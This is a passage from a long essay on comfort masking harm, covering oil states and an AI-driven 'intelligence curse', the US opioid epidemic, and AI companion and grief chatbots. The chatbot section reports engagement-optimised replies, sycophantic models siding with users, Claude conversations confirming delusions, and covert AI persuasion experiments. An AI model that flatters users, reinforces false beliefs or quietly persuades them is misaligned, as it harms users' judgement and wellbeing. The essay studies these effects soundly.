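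Andersen and Ross (2014) reply in *The Big Oil Change* that most of those two centuries are irrelevant. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person a year before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and for the first time many rulers could rely on oil revenue to fund their governments.

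Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that the pattern changed around 1980. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of countries with at least $500 of oil income per person. The result also held when they compared each country with itself over time.

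They also criticised how Haber and Menaldo counted individual successes. Haber and Menaldo judged that 45 of the 53 states that relied on natural resources had either benefited politically or suffered no harm, largely because most had become more democratic. But countries without oil had become more democratic much faster, so a state's becoming more democratic doesn't show that its resources did no harm.

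Smith and Waldner accept that oil affects politics but think the curse is confined almost entirely to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American oil producers became democratic, and so did Mexico and Indonesia after long authoritarian rule. Smith and Waldner also argue that the small Gulf principalities distort the comparison through survivorship bias, the error of judging only from cases that lasted. After correcting for it, they found no evidence of a curse, and they suspect that oil has helped some new democracies survive. Ross's earlier figures partly support them. Separating out the Arabian Peninsula reduced the estimated effect of oil by about 60%, though the rest was still statistically significant.

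Andersen and Ross make a good case that it matters who gets the oil money, and Smith and Waldner make an equally good case that the money alone doesn't decide the outcome. The Gulf monarchies are therefore strong evidence that comfort without political say can last for generations, but weak evidence that a country with elections would end up the same way.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the theory to AI that can do almost any human job. They argue that such AI would resemble oil more than the plough or the computer, because it takes enormous capital to develop and a few companies and states would probably control it. These companies and states would then earn most of their income without needing ordinary people.

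Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine expect companies and states to stop investing in people whose work they don't need. Today a government that pays for schools gets more productive taxpayers, but it would lose that benefit if AI did the work. Drago and Laine point out that teachers will lose their jobs if nobody has a reason to fund schools, even if parents still want human teachers.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of the state's revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If other rich countries came to rely on AI companies to a similar extent, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was taking hold. This could be a useful early warning, but people would have to look for it in government budgets,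 because a family whose benefits still arrive on time can't feel that the taxes funding them now come from a few companies instead of millions of workers.

Oil states have two limits that an AI-funded state might lack. Their oil will eventually run out or lose its value, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI systems would keep improving. Oil states also need people to run the ministries and serve in the army, but AI systems and robots could take over much of this work.

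Norway escaped the resource curse and has saved over $300,000 per citizen in its oil fund. Drago and Laine attribute this to good government, noting that Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected to their comparison of Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, because the two countries differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large windfall, but the Norwegian state has never been able to do without its citizens. If oil supplies 30% of its revenue, the other 70% comes from elsewhere, much of it from people who work.

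Drago and Laine also consider Oman's route, in which the threat of revolt forces a ruler to provide welfare. They reject it as a model for autocracies with advanced AI, arguing that the ruler's underlying incentives would stay the same and that a ruler who gave way once could later return to repression. Besides the surveillance that Kulveit and colleagues fear, the ruler might have cheap autonomous drones that could defeat an armed uprising.

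The second of these objections is weaker than the others. Eibl and Hertog note that welfare programmes tend to last, because cutting them gives opponents something to organise around. Oman's child mortality was still very low more than thirty years after the rebels lost. But the risk of organised opposition restrains a ruler only if he fears it, and if the last objection is right, he would not. If Drago and Laine are right about surveillance and drones, hungry people in an AI-funded state would be worse placed than the Dhofar rebels, however clearly they understood who was to blame.

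The same LessWrong commenter found the whole scenario implausible because it seems to assume that AI stops improving when it can do every job but is not yet dangerous in itself, and that a handful of organisations then control roughly equal systems indefinitely. This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast, but it doesn't rule out several years in which governments rely on AI income and have to decide how much to share.

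### Losing savings and losing a pension

Commenters on Davidson's post debated whether people without wages could safely live on shares or state payments. One, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, argued that both depend on the state, which would have to protect the shares or collect the taxes, so people would rely on it more than before. Davidson asked why, since property already depends completely on the state and someone who lives on shares needs the same legal protection as someone who owns them today.

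Another participant, answering for the co-author, said that a single theft does limited damage to someone who can still earn wages. "If I lose my savings but can still work, I don't starve," the participant wrote, adding that a pensioner who loses a pension might starve.

Suppose two households each spend $3,000 a month, and the law protects both equally well. One earns the money in wages and has $50,000 in the bank, while the other lives entirely on dividends or a state payment. If that protection fails and the government confiscates both households' assets and stops all dividends and state payments, the first household loses $50,000 but can still buy food next month with its wages, while the second has no income.

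Davidson agreed that the state would matter more to people who needed tax-funded payments, but expected many people to own enough capital to do without them. Those people would be protected from benefit cuts, but not from a government that seized their capital. Today's pensioners offer some reassurance, because they do little paid work and yet in most rich democracies no government would dare to stop their pensions. They vote in large numbers, and younger workers expect to need pensions of their own. Many pensioners also have children with jobs who could help them, but in a society where nobody earned wages, no one would have working relatives to turn to.

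People in that society might have no warning from hunger until the month the payments stopped. They could not then threaten to strike, and they would have little money left to support a long campaign. Omanis in the 1960s had no important labour to withhold from the Sultan either, but they were hungry for years before the coup and could organise and fight during that time.

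## Opioids in the United States: pain relieved while deaths rose

Little except food could have relieved the hunger that drove many of Oman's rebels. Physical pain is easier to suppress, and opioids such as morphine, oxycodone, heroin and fentanyl can do it within minutes. From the late 1990s American doctors prescribed opioids very widely, and overdose deaths rose for most of the next 25 years.

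### How pain works as a warning

Pain usually begins in nociceptors, nerve endings that respond to heat, pressure or chemicals strong enough to damage tissue. They send signals to the spinal cord, where a reflex can pull a hand off a hot stove before the person feels anything. Other nerve cells carry the signals to the brain. Some brain regions process the location of the injury and the intensity of the sensation. Others, including the anterior cingulate cortex, make the sensation unpleasant and produce the urge to end it.

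Pain can become less distressing even when the sensation remains. Patients on morphine sometimes tell their doctors that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. The review *Modulation of the Negative Affective Dimension of Pain* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a low dose of morphine to rats with nerve damage. The rats still pulled a paw away at the same pressure as before, but they made less effort to avoid the place where the paw was pressed. Injecting morphine directly into the anterior cingulate cortex had the same effect.

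Most human and animal studies suggest that opioids reduce the unpleasantness of pain more than the sensation. If so, an opioid can leave people aware of an injury while removing much of their reason to do anything about it. In the mouse study *Pharmacological sensitivity of reflexive and nonreflexive outcomes*, however, morphine reduced writhing after a painful injection but did not restore the animals' interest in a reward, which suggests that it relieved only the sensory side of pain.

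People with congenital insensitivity to pain never feel the pain that would warn them of an injury. In 2006 the geneticist Geoffrey Woods and colleagues described six children from northern Pakistan who had never felt pain because a mutation had disabled a channel that pain-sensing nerves need to fire. They could feel touch and warmth. All six had bitten their lips or tongues badly in early childhood, and two had lost the end of the tongue. Most had broken bones or bone infections that doctors found only after the child limped or stopped using a limb. The researchers first learned of the condition through a boy who put knives through his arms and walked on hot coals as street theatre. He died at about fourteen after jumping off a roof.

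Opioids weaken a second warning. Rising carbon dioxide in the blood normally creates a desperate urge to breathe, and opioids dull both that urge and the brain's automatic response. This is why doctors give small doses of morphine to patients who are short of breath. A large dose can stop a sleeping person's breathing. Someone dying of an overdose may therefore feel nothing wrong, and the first people to feel the loss are the relatives or friends who find the body.

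### From the fifth vital sign to fentanyl

Doctors had good reason to take pain more seriously, because in the 1980s many patients with cancer or surgical wounds got too little relief, partly because their doctors feared addiction. In 1995 James Campbell, then president of the American Pain Society, urged doctors to assess pain as diligently as the four vital signs: temperature, pulse, breathing and blood pressure. The veterans' health system adopted pain as the "fifth vital sign" in 1999, and the body that accredits most American hospitals required them to assess it from 2001.

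A nurse can measure the other four vital signs with instruments, but has to ask about pain, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is a proxy for a private feeling, so if it drops from eight to three, someone reading the chart can't tell whether the injury is healing or the patient has taken a pill. Recording the score didn't guarantee relief. At a veterans' clinic in Los Angeles, Richard Mularski and colleagues compared 300 visits before the policy with 300 afterwards and found no improvement in how doctors managed pain. About half the patients who reported substantial pain under the new policy got no new treatment for it.

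Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, surveys patients after they leave hospital, and the survey included questions about how well staff had controlled their pain. From October 2012, the answers affected how much Medicare paid each hospital. Many doctors complained that this rewarded them for handing out opioids.

The sums were small, though. In the first year, 1% of Medicare's basic payments depended on hospitals' scores, and pain made up about 3% of the score, so a hospital that received $100 million stood to loseroughly $30,000 over pain. Prescribing also peaked in 2012, so the payments can't explain the earlier rise. Managers may still have pressed doctors for better scores, because Medicare had been publishing the results since 2008. Medicare later dropped pain from the formula but maintained that it knew of no studies linking the pain questions to overprescribing.

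Marketing probably mattered more. Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release oxycodone tablet, in 1996. Its sales representatives told doctors that the slow release made addiction less likely, although crushing the tablet defeated it. Sales grew from $48 million in 1996 to about $1.1 billion in 2000. Advocates of wider prescribing often cited a five-sentence letter from 1980 that reported only four cases of addiction among nearly 12,000 hospital patients. Those patients had taken opioids under supervision, so the letter was poor evidence about people taking them at home for years. In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misleading the public about OxyContin's risks. By 2012 American pharmacies were filling about 255 million opioid prescriptions a year, roughly four for every five people.

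Many patients did feel better. Someone recovering from an operation needs relief for a few days or weeks, when the pain is of little use as a warning. But over months the body adapts, and the same dose relieves less pain. Missing a dose brings on withdrawal, with aches, sweating and anxiety, which the next pill soon ends. Each pill then feels to the patient like proof that the drug works, even when it relieves discomfort that earlier pills caused.

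In a 2018 trial, Erin Krebs and colleagues tested the long-term benefit of opioids by giving 240 veterans with chronic back, hip or knee pain either opioids or other painkillers for a year. The two groups coped about equally well with daily life, and the opioid group reported slightly more pain, 4.0 against 3.5 on a ten-point scale. No patient could have discovered this alone, because patients can't feel how much pain they would have had on a different drug.

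Around 2010, Purdue made OxyContin harder to crush, and regulators and doctors began to restrict prescriptions. Some people who depended on the pills switched to heroin, which was becoming cheaper, better and easier to find, as Anne Case and Angus Deaton noted in *Rising morbidity and mortality in midlife among white non-Hispanic Americans* (2015). Dealers then began to mix fentanyl, which is about fifty times as strong, into heroin. Fentanyl also spread into stimulants and counterfeit pills, so many people took it without knowing. Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, count 403,000 overdose deaths involving fentanyl between 2015 and 2023. The restrictions came too late for people who were already dependent, and pushed some of them towards a more dangerous supply.

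### A reversal in the death records

Case and Deaton combined death records with population surveys to study Americans aged 45 to 54. From 1978 to 1998, the death rate among white Americans of that age fell by about 2% a year, in line with other rich countries. After that, the rate among non-Hispanic white Americans rose by about half a percent a year, while it kept falling in the other countries. Between 1999 and 2013 it rose by 34 deaths per 100,000, to 415. Deaths from drug and alcohol poisoning, suicide and chronic liver disease rose by 37 per 100,000, more than the whole increase. The overall rate rose by 134 among those with no education beyond high school and fell by 57 among those with a bachelor's degree.

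They published these findings in November 2015, about sixteen years after the reversal began. Americans knew about opioid addiction well before then, and other researchers had noticed the increases in overdoses and suicides. But apparently nobody had realised that these deaths were numerous enough to make a whole age group's death rate rise. The regular reports of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, didn't show the reversal, perhaps because it appears only when someone separates the figures by both age and race. One extra death a year for every 3,000 people is also too few for anyone to notice among their acquaintances.

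Case and Deaton calculated that 96,000 fewer middle-aged white Americans would have died between 1999 and 2013 if their death rate had stayed at its 1998 level, and 488,500 fewer if it had kept falling as before. About four-fifths of the larger number therefore comes from an improvement that did not happen, and people had no way of feeling its absence. A widow in Ohio knew that her husband had died, but not that similar men in France were increasingly likely to survive.

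In the surveys from 2011 to 2013, one in three people in the group reported chronic joint pain, and the share who said they were unable to work had roughly doubled since the late 1990s, to 9%. So opioids hadn't removed pain as a warning across the population. Case and Deaton couldn't tell whether the rise in pain or the rise in prescribing came first, and people might have reported even more pain without the drugs. But a patient who complained of pain was likely to get a prescription, which did nothing about bad working conditions or a failing local economy if those were part of the cause.

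Critics soon pointed out that Case and Deaton hadn't adjusted for age within the ten-year group, even though the large baby-boom generation was moving into it. According to the Richmond Fed's *The Mortality Gap*, the group's average age rose from 49.3 to 49.7, a small shift that matters because death rates climb steeply with age. The statistician Andrew Gelman estimated in *Age adjustment mortality update* (2015) that it could account for the entire increase in death rates, while the sociologist Philip Cohen put its share at about half. Gelman still considered the finding important, because death rates in other countries and among Hispanic Americans had fallen by around 30%, far more than ageing within the group could explain. The criticism weakens the claim that death rates rose, but has little effect on the finding that they failed to fall as they did in these other populations.

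Others objected to the focus on white people. Native Americans had the largest increase in midlife deaths, 34% since 2000, according to *The U.S. Health Care System on the Eve of the Covid-19 Epidemic*. Case and Deaton's figures show that black Americans aged 45 to 54 died at a rate of 582 per 100,000 in 2013, well above the white rate that had caused alarm. The black rate had been falling, so there was no reversal to discover, and people more easily mistake a high death rate for a normal one when it has lasted for generations.

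Researchers also disagreed about the cause. In *Mortality and morbidity in the 21st century* (2017), Case and Deaton wrote of "deaths of despair". *Unpacking Psychological Vulnerabilities in Deaths of Despair* points out that researchers had inferred the despair from the way people died and had hardly measured it. Later surveys found that life satisfaction had dropped among poorer Americans, but this doesn't show how many would have died if the drugs had been scarcer. Reducing despair could take decades, whereas a government can restrict prescriptions within a few years. Case and Deaton (2017) themselves named overprescribing as an obvious target.

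### Why so much grief stayed private

*An Overlooked Emergency* (Athey, Kilmer and Cerel, 2024) estimated from a national survey of more than 2,000 adults that 42% of Americans personally knew someone who had died of an overdose. Most of them knew more than one person who had (Alison Athey, *42% of Americans Know Someone Who Died of Overdose*, RAND, 2025). About a third of the bereaved, or more than one in eight of all adults, said that an overdose death had disrupted their lives.

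A second survey found a lower figure. *Experience of Personal Loss Due to Drug Overdose Among US Adults* (Kennedy-Hendricks, Ettman and colleagues, 2024) reported that 32% of adults knew someone who had died of an overdose and 19% had lost a relative or close friend. The two surveys used different panels, and people don't always know how an acquaintance died. Even 32% is more than 80 million adults.

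Shame kept many mourners quiet. Athey has heard of some being told that the dead person's life had no value, and others expect such remarks and grieve alone. Researchers and health workers were also busy trying to prevent more deaths, so they paid little attention to the bereaved.

Stigma can't be the whole explanation, because AIDS was heavily stigmatised too and the public was far more aware of it. Many gay men in New York and San Francisco already belonged to the same circles and organisations, and people with the disease campaigned alongside people whose friends had died of it. Overdoses killed people in thousands of towns, where a bereaved family might not know of another in the same position, and most of the bereaved had no easy way to find out how many of them there were.

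Some people felt the loss, saw that it was abnormal and traced it to OxyContin within about five years of the drug's launch. Art Van Zee, a doctor in the coalfields of south-western Virginia, saw addiction spreading among local patients and wrote to Purdue in 2000. He then helped gather thousands of signatures on a petition asking the government to withdraw OxyContin until the company made it safer. In Philadelphia, Ed Bisch lost his 18-year-old son to the drug in 2001 and started a website that attracted other bereaved parents.

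They had too little leverage to get OxyContin withdrawn. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, strengthened the drug's warnings in 2001 but left it on the market. Purdue's president, Richard Sackler, offered another explanation for the deaths, writing in an email that year that the people abusing the drug were the culprits. Anyone who accepted this would blame the dead, which gave their families one more reason to say nothing.

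Losses were also most common among people with little money. Kennedy-Hendricks and colleagues found that 51% of adults on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, knew someone who had died, compared with 28% of those with commercial insurance. Bereavement had a modest political effect. People who knew someone who had died had 37% higher odds of rating addiction as a very or extremely important priority. The estimate for those who had lost a relative or close friend was 26% higher odds, but it was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Large majorities of people without such a loss already called addiction a priority, which left limited room for grief to increase support.

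### The fall in deaths since 2023

Annual overdose deaths fell from 105,007 in 2023 to 79,384 in 2024, according to the CDC report *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (2026). The 2025 total was 69,973, according to provisional figures in CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). In *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*, Dasgupta (2026) estimates 66,937 deaths for the twelve months to April 2026, about 40% below the peak in August 2023. That is still more than 180 deaths a day. About a quarter of a million people have died since the peak, so the number of bereaved Americans has kept growing even as annual deaths have fallen.

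Drug overdose deaths rose in 430 counties over the year to March 2026, though they fell in 842 (Jennings, 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*). In the western states, where dealers have been switching from counterfeit pills to stronger powder, fentanyl concentrations in the urine of patients in addiction treatment had nearly quadrupled in two years, according to the CDC report.

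Midgette and Reuter doubt that naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, or wider access to treatment caused most of the fall in overdose deaths, though officials often credit them. If bystanders with naloxone were rescuing many more people, the share of patients who had received it before an ambulance arrived should have risen sharply, but it rose only from about 16% to 20%. Ambulance crews were also treating fewer overdoses in total. A 2023 reform let many more doctors prescribe buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction, yet the number of patients taking it hardly changed.

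Changes in the drugs themselves look more important. Research reported in Fortune's *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years* (2026) suggests that fentanyl became scarcer and weaker, perhaps because China restricted the chemicals that producers need. Part of the evidence is that more American drug users wrote on Reddit in 2023 about a fentanyl "drought". The link to China remains uncertain because little is known about what its government did.

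Another possible cause is xylazine, an animal tranquilliser that dealers mix into fentanyl and that can leave users with rotting wounds. In one set of interviews that Midgette and Reuter cite, 46 of 52 people who had recently survived an overdose said they had responded by using less, changing how they took the drug or stopping. This is weak evidence about the whole country, but it fits the detection objection well. The wounds are visible and painful, and users can trace them to a particular product and act without persuading a government.

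A grimmer explanation is that many of the people most at risk have already died. Midgette and Reuter find little evidence for this and regard the decline in deaths as largely a puzzle. They also complain that the United States has weakened the data systems that would help to explain it. In 2013 the government ended a programme of interviews with people under arrest, and in 2017 it stopped giving researchers detailed data on drug prices and purity. Without such data, it is hard to tell whether a treatment programme or a shortage of chemicals is saving lives.

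Some bereaved parents now campaign publicly over drug policy. *U.S. overdose deaths fell again in 2025* (Stobbe, 2026) describes a group of mothers protesting against policies that emphasise punishment. One of them, Kimberly Douglas, founded Black Moms Against Overdose after her 17-year-old son died. They were campaigning as the federal government withdrew funding for test strips that detect lethal additives. Lawsuits against opioid companies have also produced billions of dollars in settlements, and some of that money pays for prevention and treatment.

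### When relieving pain is the right aim

Even so, pain is bad for people. Severe pain can ruin sleep and work, and it raises the risk of suicide. After some American doctors responded to the overdose crisis by abruptly cutting patients' opioid doses, the Food and Drug Administration warned in 2019 of withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicides. In many poor countries, people still die of cancer without any morphine.

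Relief hides a problem only if nobody deals with the cause. Surgeons used to withhold painkillers from patients with severe abdominal pain, fearing that relief would hide a burst appendix. Later trials found that opioids didn't make diagnostic mistakes more common, since the pain had already brought patients to hospital, where surgeons could still examine them and order tests.

Palliative sedation goes further, because it deliberately removes a dying person's awareness of suffering. Doctors use it when breathlessness, agitation or pain is unbearable and other treatments have failed. They usually give a sedative such as midazolam, and increase the dose only until the patient is comfortable. Some patients need only light or temporary sedation, while others sleep deeply until they die. Guidelines generally reserve continuous deep sedation for people with hours or days to live, and recommend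 discussing it beforehand with the patient or, if that is impossible, the family.

The warning has no further use here, because everyone knows what is causing the distress and no one can cure it. A 2015 review of 14 studies found no evidence that sedation shortened life, although none of them assigned patients to it at random. People still disagree about sedating patients whose suffering is mainly fear or a loss of meaning, because doctors find it harder to judge whether they have exhausted other kinds of help. Once patients are asleep they can't report distress, so nurses watch for grimacing, restlessness and laboured breathing, and doctors adjust the dose.

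## AI companions and grief chatbots: comfort as a product

Loneliness makes people look for company, much as hunger makes them look for food, and many now turn to chatbots for it. A companion app is a chatbot that plays a friend or romantic partner. It offers comfort at any hour, and the company that runs it earns more if users keep coming back, whether or not they have anyone else to talk to.

### How companion apps work and what they earn

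Each app runs on a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce plausible replies. The developer adds hidden instructions that give the model a name and a personality. For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues built a typical companion called Jessie from a model made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They instructed the model to be caring and friendly without gushing. After every ten messages, the model wrote a summary of at most 200 words covering what it had learned about the user, for use in later conversations. If the user stopped typing for two minutes, Jessie sent a message to check that they were still there.

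Most companion apps offer basic conversation free and charge for extras, so they earn little from a user who chats twice and leaves. In 2023 Robert Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research, which runs one of these apps, described how they had made conversations last longer. They trained a second model to predict which replies would keep a user talking. The chatbot then drafted several replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. Time spent talking is a poor proxy for how much the companion helps, because someone with no friends may talk to it all evening whether or not it helps.

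General assistants such as ChatGPT learn partly from people's approval. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, explain that developers usually collect people's judgements of rival answers, train a "preference model" to predict those judgements, and adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well. People usually judge an answer within minutes of reading it, so this training tends to favour advice that feels good immediately over advice that annoys them now but helps them next month.

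OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT so flattering that users mocked it online and the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check.

Milder flattery is harder to spot. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the forum's users had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models still sided with that person 51% of the time.

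Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Half of the chatbots were flattering. After eight rounds, people who had talked to a flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers 9% higher.

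Training on preferences doesn't always make this worse. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgement, for example by telling someone what to do about a relationship. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used an ordinary preference model to choose the best. The chosen replies took over the user's judgement about as often as the rest did, so selecting by preference did little to increase or reduce the problem.

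### Less lonely for an hour

De Freitas and colleagues asked online workers how lonely they felt before and after spending 15 minutes in one of several ways. Average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 on a 100-point scale among those who talked to an AI companion, and by almost the same amount, from 38.4 to 31.3, among those who exchanged messages with another person. Those who did nothing became lonelier.

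The other person was a stranger recruited through the same website, so we can't learn from this experiment whether a chatbot is as good as a friend. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes another study in which people texted either an AI companion or a randomly assigned human peer every day. Texting the human reduced loneliness more, although those pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have helped.

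In a longer experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 314 people talked to Jessie daily for a week. Their loneliness fell by about six points per session on average. But a comparison group that only answered the questions became less lonely over the week at least as quickly. Jessie's users also seem to have started each day about as lonely as that group, so the relief from each session apparently wore off by the next day.

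When De Freitas and colleagues gave the same model different instructions, the caring version reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal, businesslike version by 2.1. Most of the difference seemed to come from whether users felt heard. The app Replika advertises this warmth, telling customers that it "genuinely cares about you".

For someone who is housebound and has outlived their friends, a daily six-point drop in loneliness is a plain benefit. That person can't go out to find company, so relieving the loneliness doesn't hide a warning they could act on. The worry is about people who could see others but don't because they feel less lonely.

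Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested longer use in a randomised trial (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. By the end, people were on average slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes.

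The finding that attracted the most attention was that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for where they had started on each measure. But participants chose how long to talk, and those having a miserable month might well have talked more because of it. Average use was only about five minutes a day, and 71.5% of participants had never used a companion app, so the trial is weak evidence about people who spend whole evenings with one.

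*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed heavily engaged with their chatbots tended to have lower well-being, and spending less time with others in person statistically accounted for most of this link. The associations were small. The study measured well-being and in-person contact in the same follow-up survey, so it couldn't show whether people became unhappy because they saw less of others or withdrew because they were unhappy.

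The best causal evidence comes from blocking people's access to chatbots. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users and blocked their access to more than thirty AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. The two-week group became a tenth of a standard deviation less lonely than the one-day group and met more people face to face. They were still less lonely two weeks after the block ended. Their general mood didn't measurably change.

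That is a small effect, and people who will give up AI for $40 a week may be unusual. It is still interesting because about 84% of these users used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not for company. During the block, some of them asked friends or colleagues questions that they would otherwise have typed into a chatbot. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to fix a spreadsheet doesn't miss the conversation they might have had with a colleague. If the result is right, a tool people used for work made them slightly lonelier, and they had no way to feel that it was the cause.

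### High ratings from people who had been misled

Anthropic has looked for more serious harm in ordinary use of its chatbot, Claude. Sharma and colleagues had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 to find those that might leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or make personal decisions for them.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made things up, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would still include about 76,000 such cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those about software.

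To find out whether users minded, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more positively than average. In a few cases, harm had evidently occurred. Some of these users had let Claude write messages to a partner or relative, sent them and then regretted it. They gave far fewer positive ratings than average. Others had come to believe something false, such as that there was a conspiracy against them, and had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting people. Their ratings were higher than average, and most of them expressed no regret.

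So the ratings reflected only the harm that users recognised, and the rest looked like success. A company that relied on user approval to find problems would fix the embarrassing messages but not the delusions. The evidence is limited because people who rate conversations aren't typical users and Claude sometimes misclassified conversations. But it's hard to see why either problem would make deluded users look more satisfied than regretful ones.

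### Chatbots that imitate the dead

In 2015 a car killed Roman Mazurenko, a young entrepreneur in Moscow. His friend Eugenia Kuyda used thousands of old text messages to build a chatbot that replied in a style similar to his. That project led to Replika, which her company released in 2017.

A grief chatbot, or deadbot, works much like any other AI companion. The user supplies messages, recordings or a description of the dead person, and a language model imitates that person's manner. The model has no access to thoughts the person never recorded. If a widow asks whether her husband forgave her, the model makes up a plausible answer.

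Most of what researchers know about these chatbots comes from interviews and online posts. In 2023 Anna Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots, some as copies of the person they had lost and others as listeners. *Remember You* (2026) describes users who valued being able to talk at any hour without wearing out their friends. One had told a friend about her grandfather's death, and the friend replied that what was done was done and she had to move forward. Another called the deadbot a crutch. Many worried about relying on it too much, and technical glitches sometimes broke the illusion.

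*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) reports very different reactions among Character.AI users to chatbots that imitate the dead. One user, who had made a chatbot of their dead dog, found that it comforted them but also made them miss her. Another saw little difference between using such a chatbot and talking to the dead at a graveside, as people have always done. Others feared that a chatbot's inventions would replace their real memories, and some found the whole idea disgusting. People who tried such a chatbot once and hated it are less likely to appear in a study of users, so we can't infer from these accounts how the average mourner would fare.

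In some treatments for severe grief, patients imagine a conversation with the person who died, and *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) considers using digital copies of the dead for this purpose. Talking to a copy in a therapist's office might help a patient accept the death, but doing so alone at home every night might help them avoid accepting it, and avoidance is one of the things that keeps grief severe. Interviews with a few willing users can't show which effect is more common.

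A deadbot normally changes how people mourn but doesn't hide the death from them, since they build the copy because they know the person has died. But Sharma and colleagues found some users who had come to believe, with Claude's encouragement, that a dead person was alive and stalking them. A family could also use a copy to deceive someone. If an elderly man hears from his son only by phone, a good imitation of the son's voice could hide the death from him for months. People who aren't told of a death feel the loss only if they would otherwise have seen the person, and they know many of their friends and relatives mainly through a screen.

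A less visible but probably more common effect is that a mourner who confides in a deadbot may say less to the neighbours, who then have less chance of noticing that several families have lost someone. They can't learn this from the chatbot unless its owner has chosen to collect and share such information.

### Covert persuasion for eight weeks

A chatbot that could quietly talk people out of their grievances would be more dangerous than one that only comforted them. In experiments where people had agreed to a conversation, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Its advantage seemed to come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to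 human writing speed and message length.

AI can mislead people in this way too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The chatbot could substantially raise or lower their belief in the theory, depending on its instructions. People found the chatbot that promoted the theory more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked it. However, a later correction reversed the increase in belief, and one recent model almost always refused to promote a conspiracy.

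Persuasion looks much weaker outside assigned conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

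The slanted answers may have had little effect because people rarely bring up economic policy with a chatbot, which left few chances to persuade them. This is a simpler explanation than people seeing through the answers. It is also somewhat reassuring, because most people probably use chatbots in a similar way. A company could make its chatbot raise the subject more often, but users would then be more likely to notice. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the power AI shows in these studies hasn't appeared in real politics. That fits the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because a successful covert campaign would be hard to see.

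The result is evidence against the idea that a chatbot could gradually persuade people that their hardship is acceptable. It is less relevant to comfort, because lonely and grieving people seek comfort out and return for more of it. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. They used their leverage as customers to keep something that soothed them.

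### Resentment and an empty stomach

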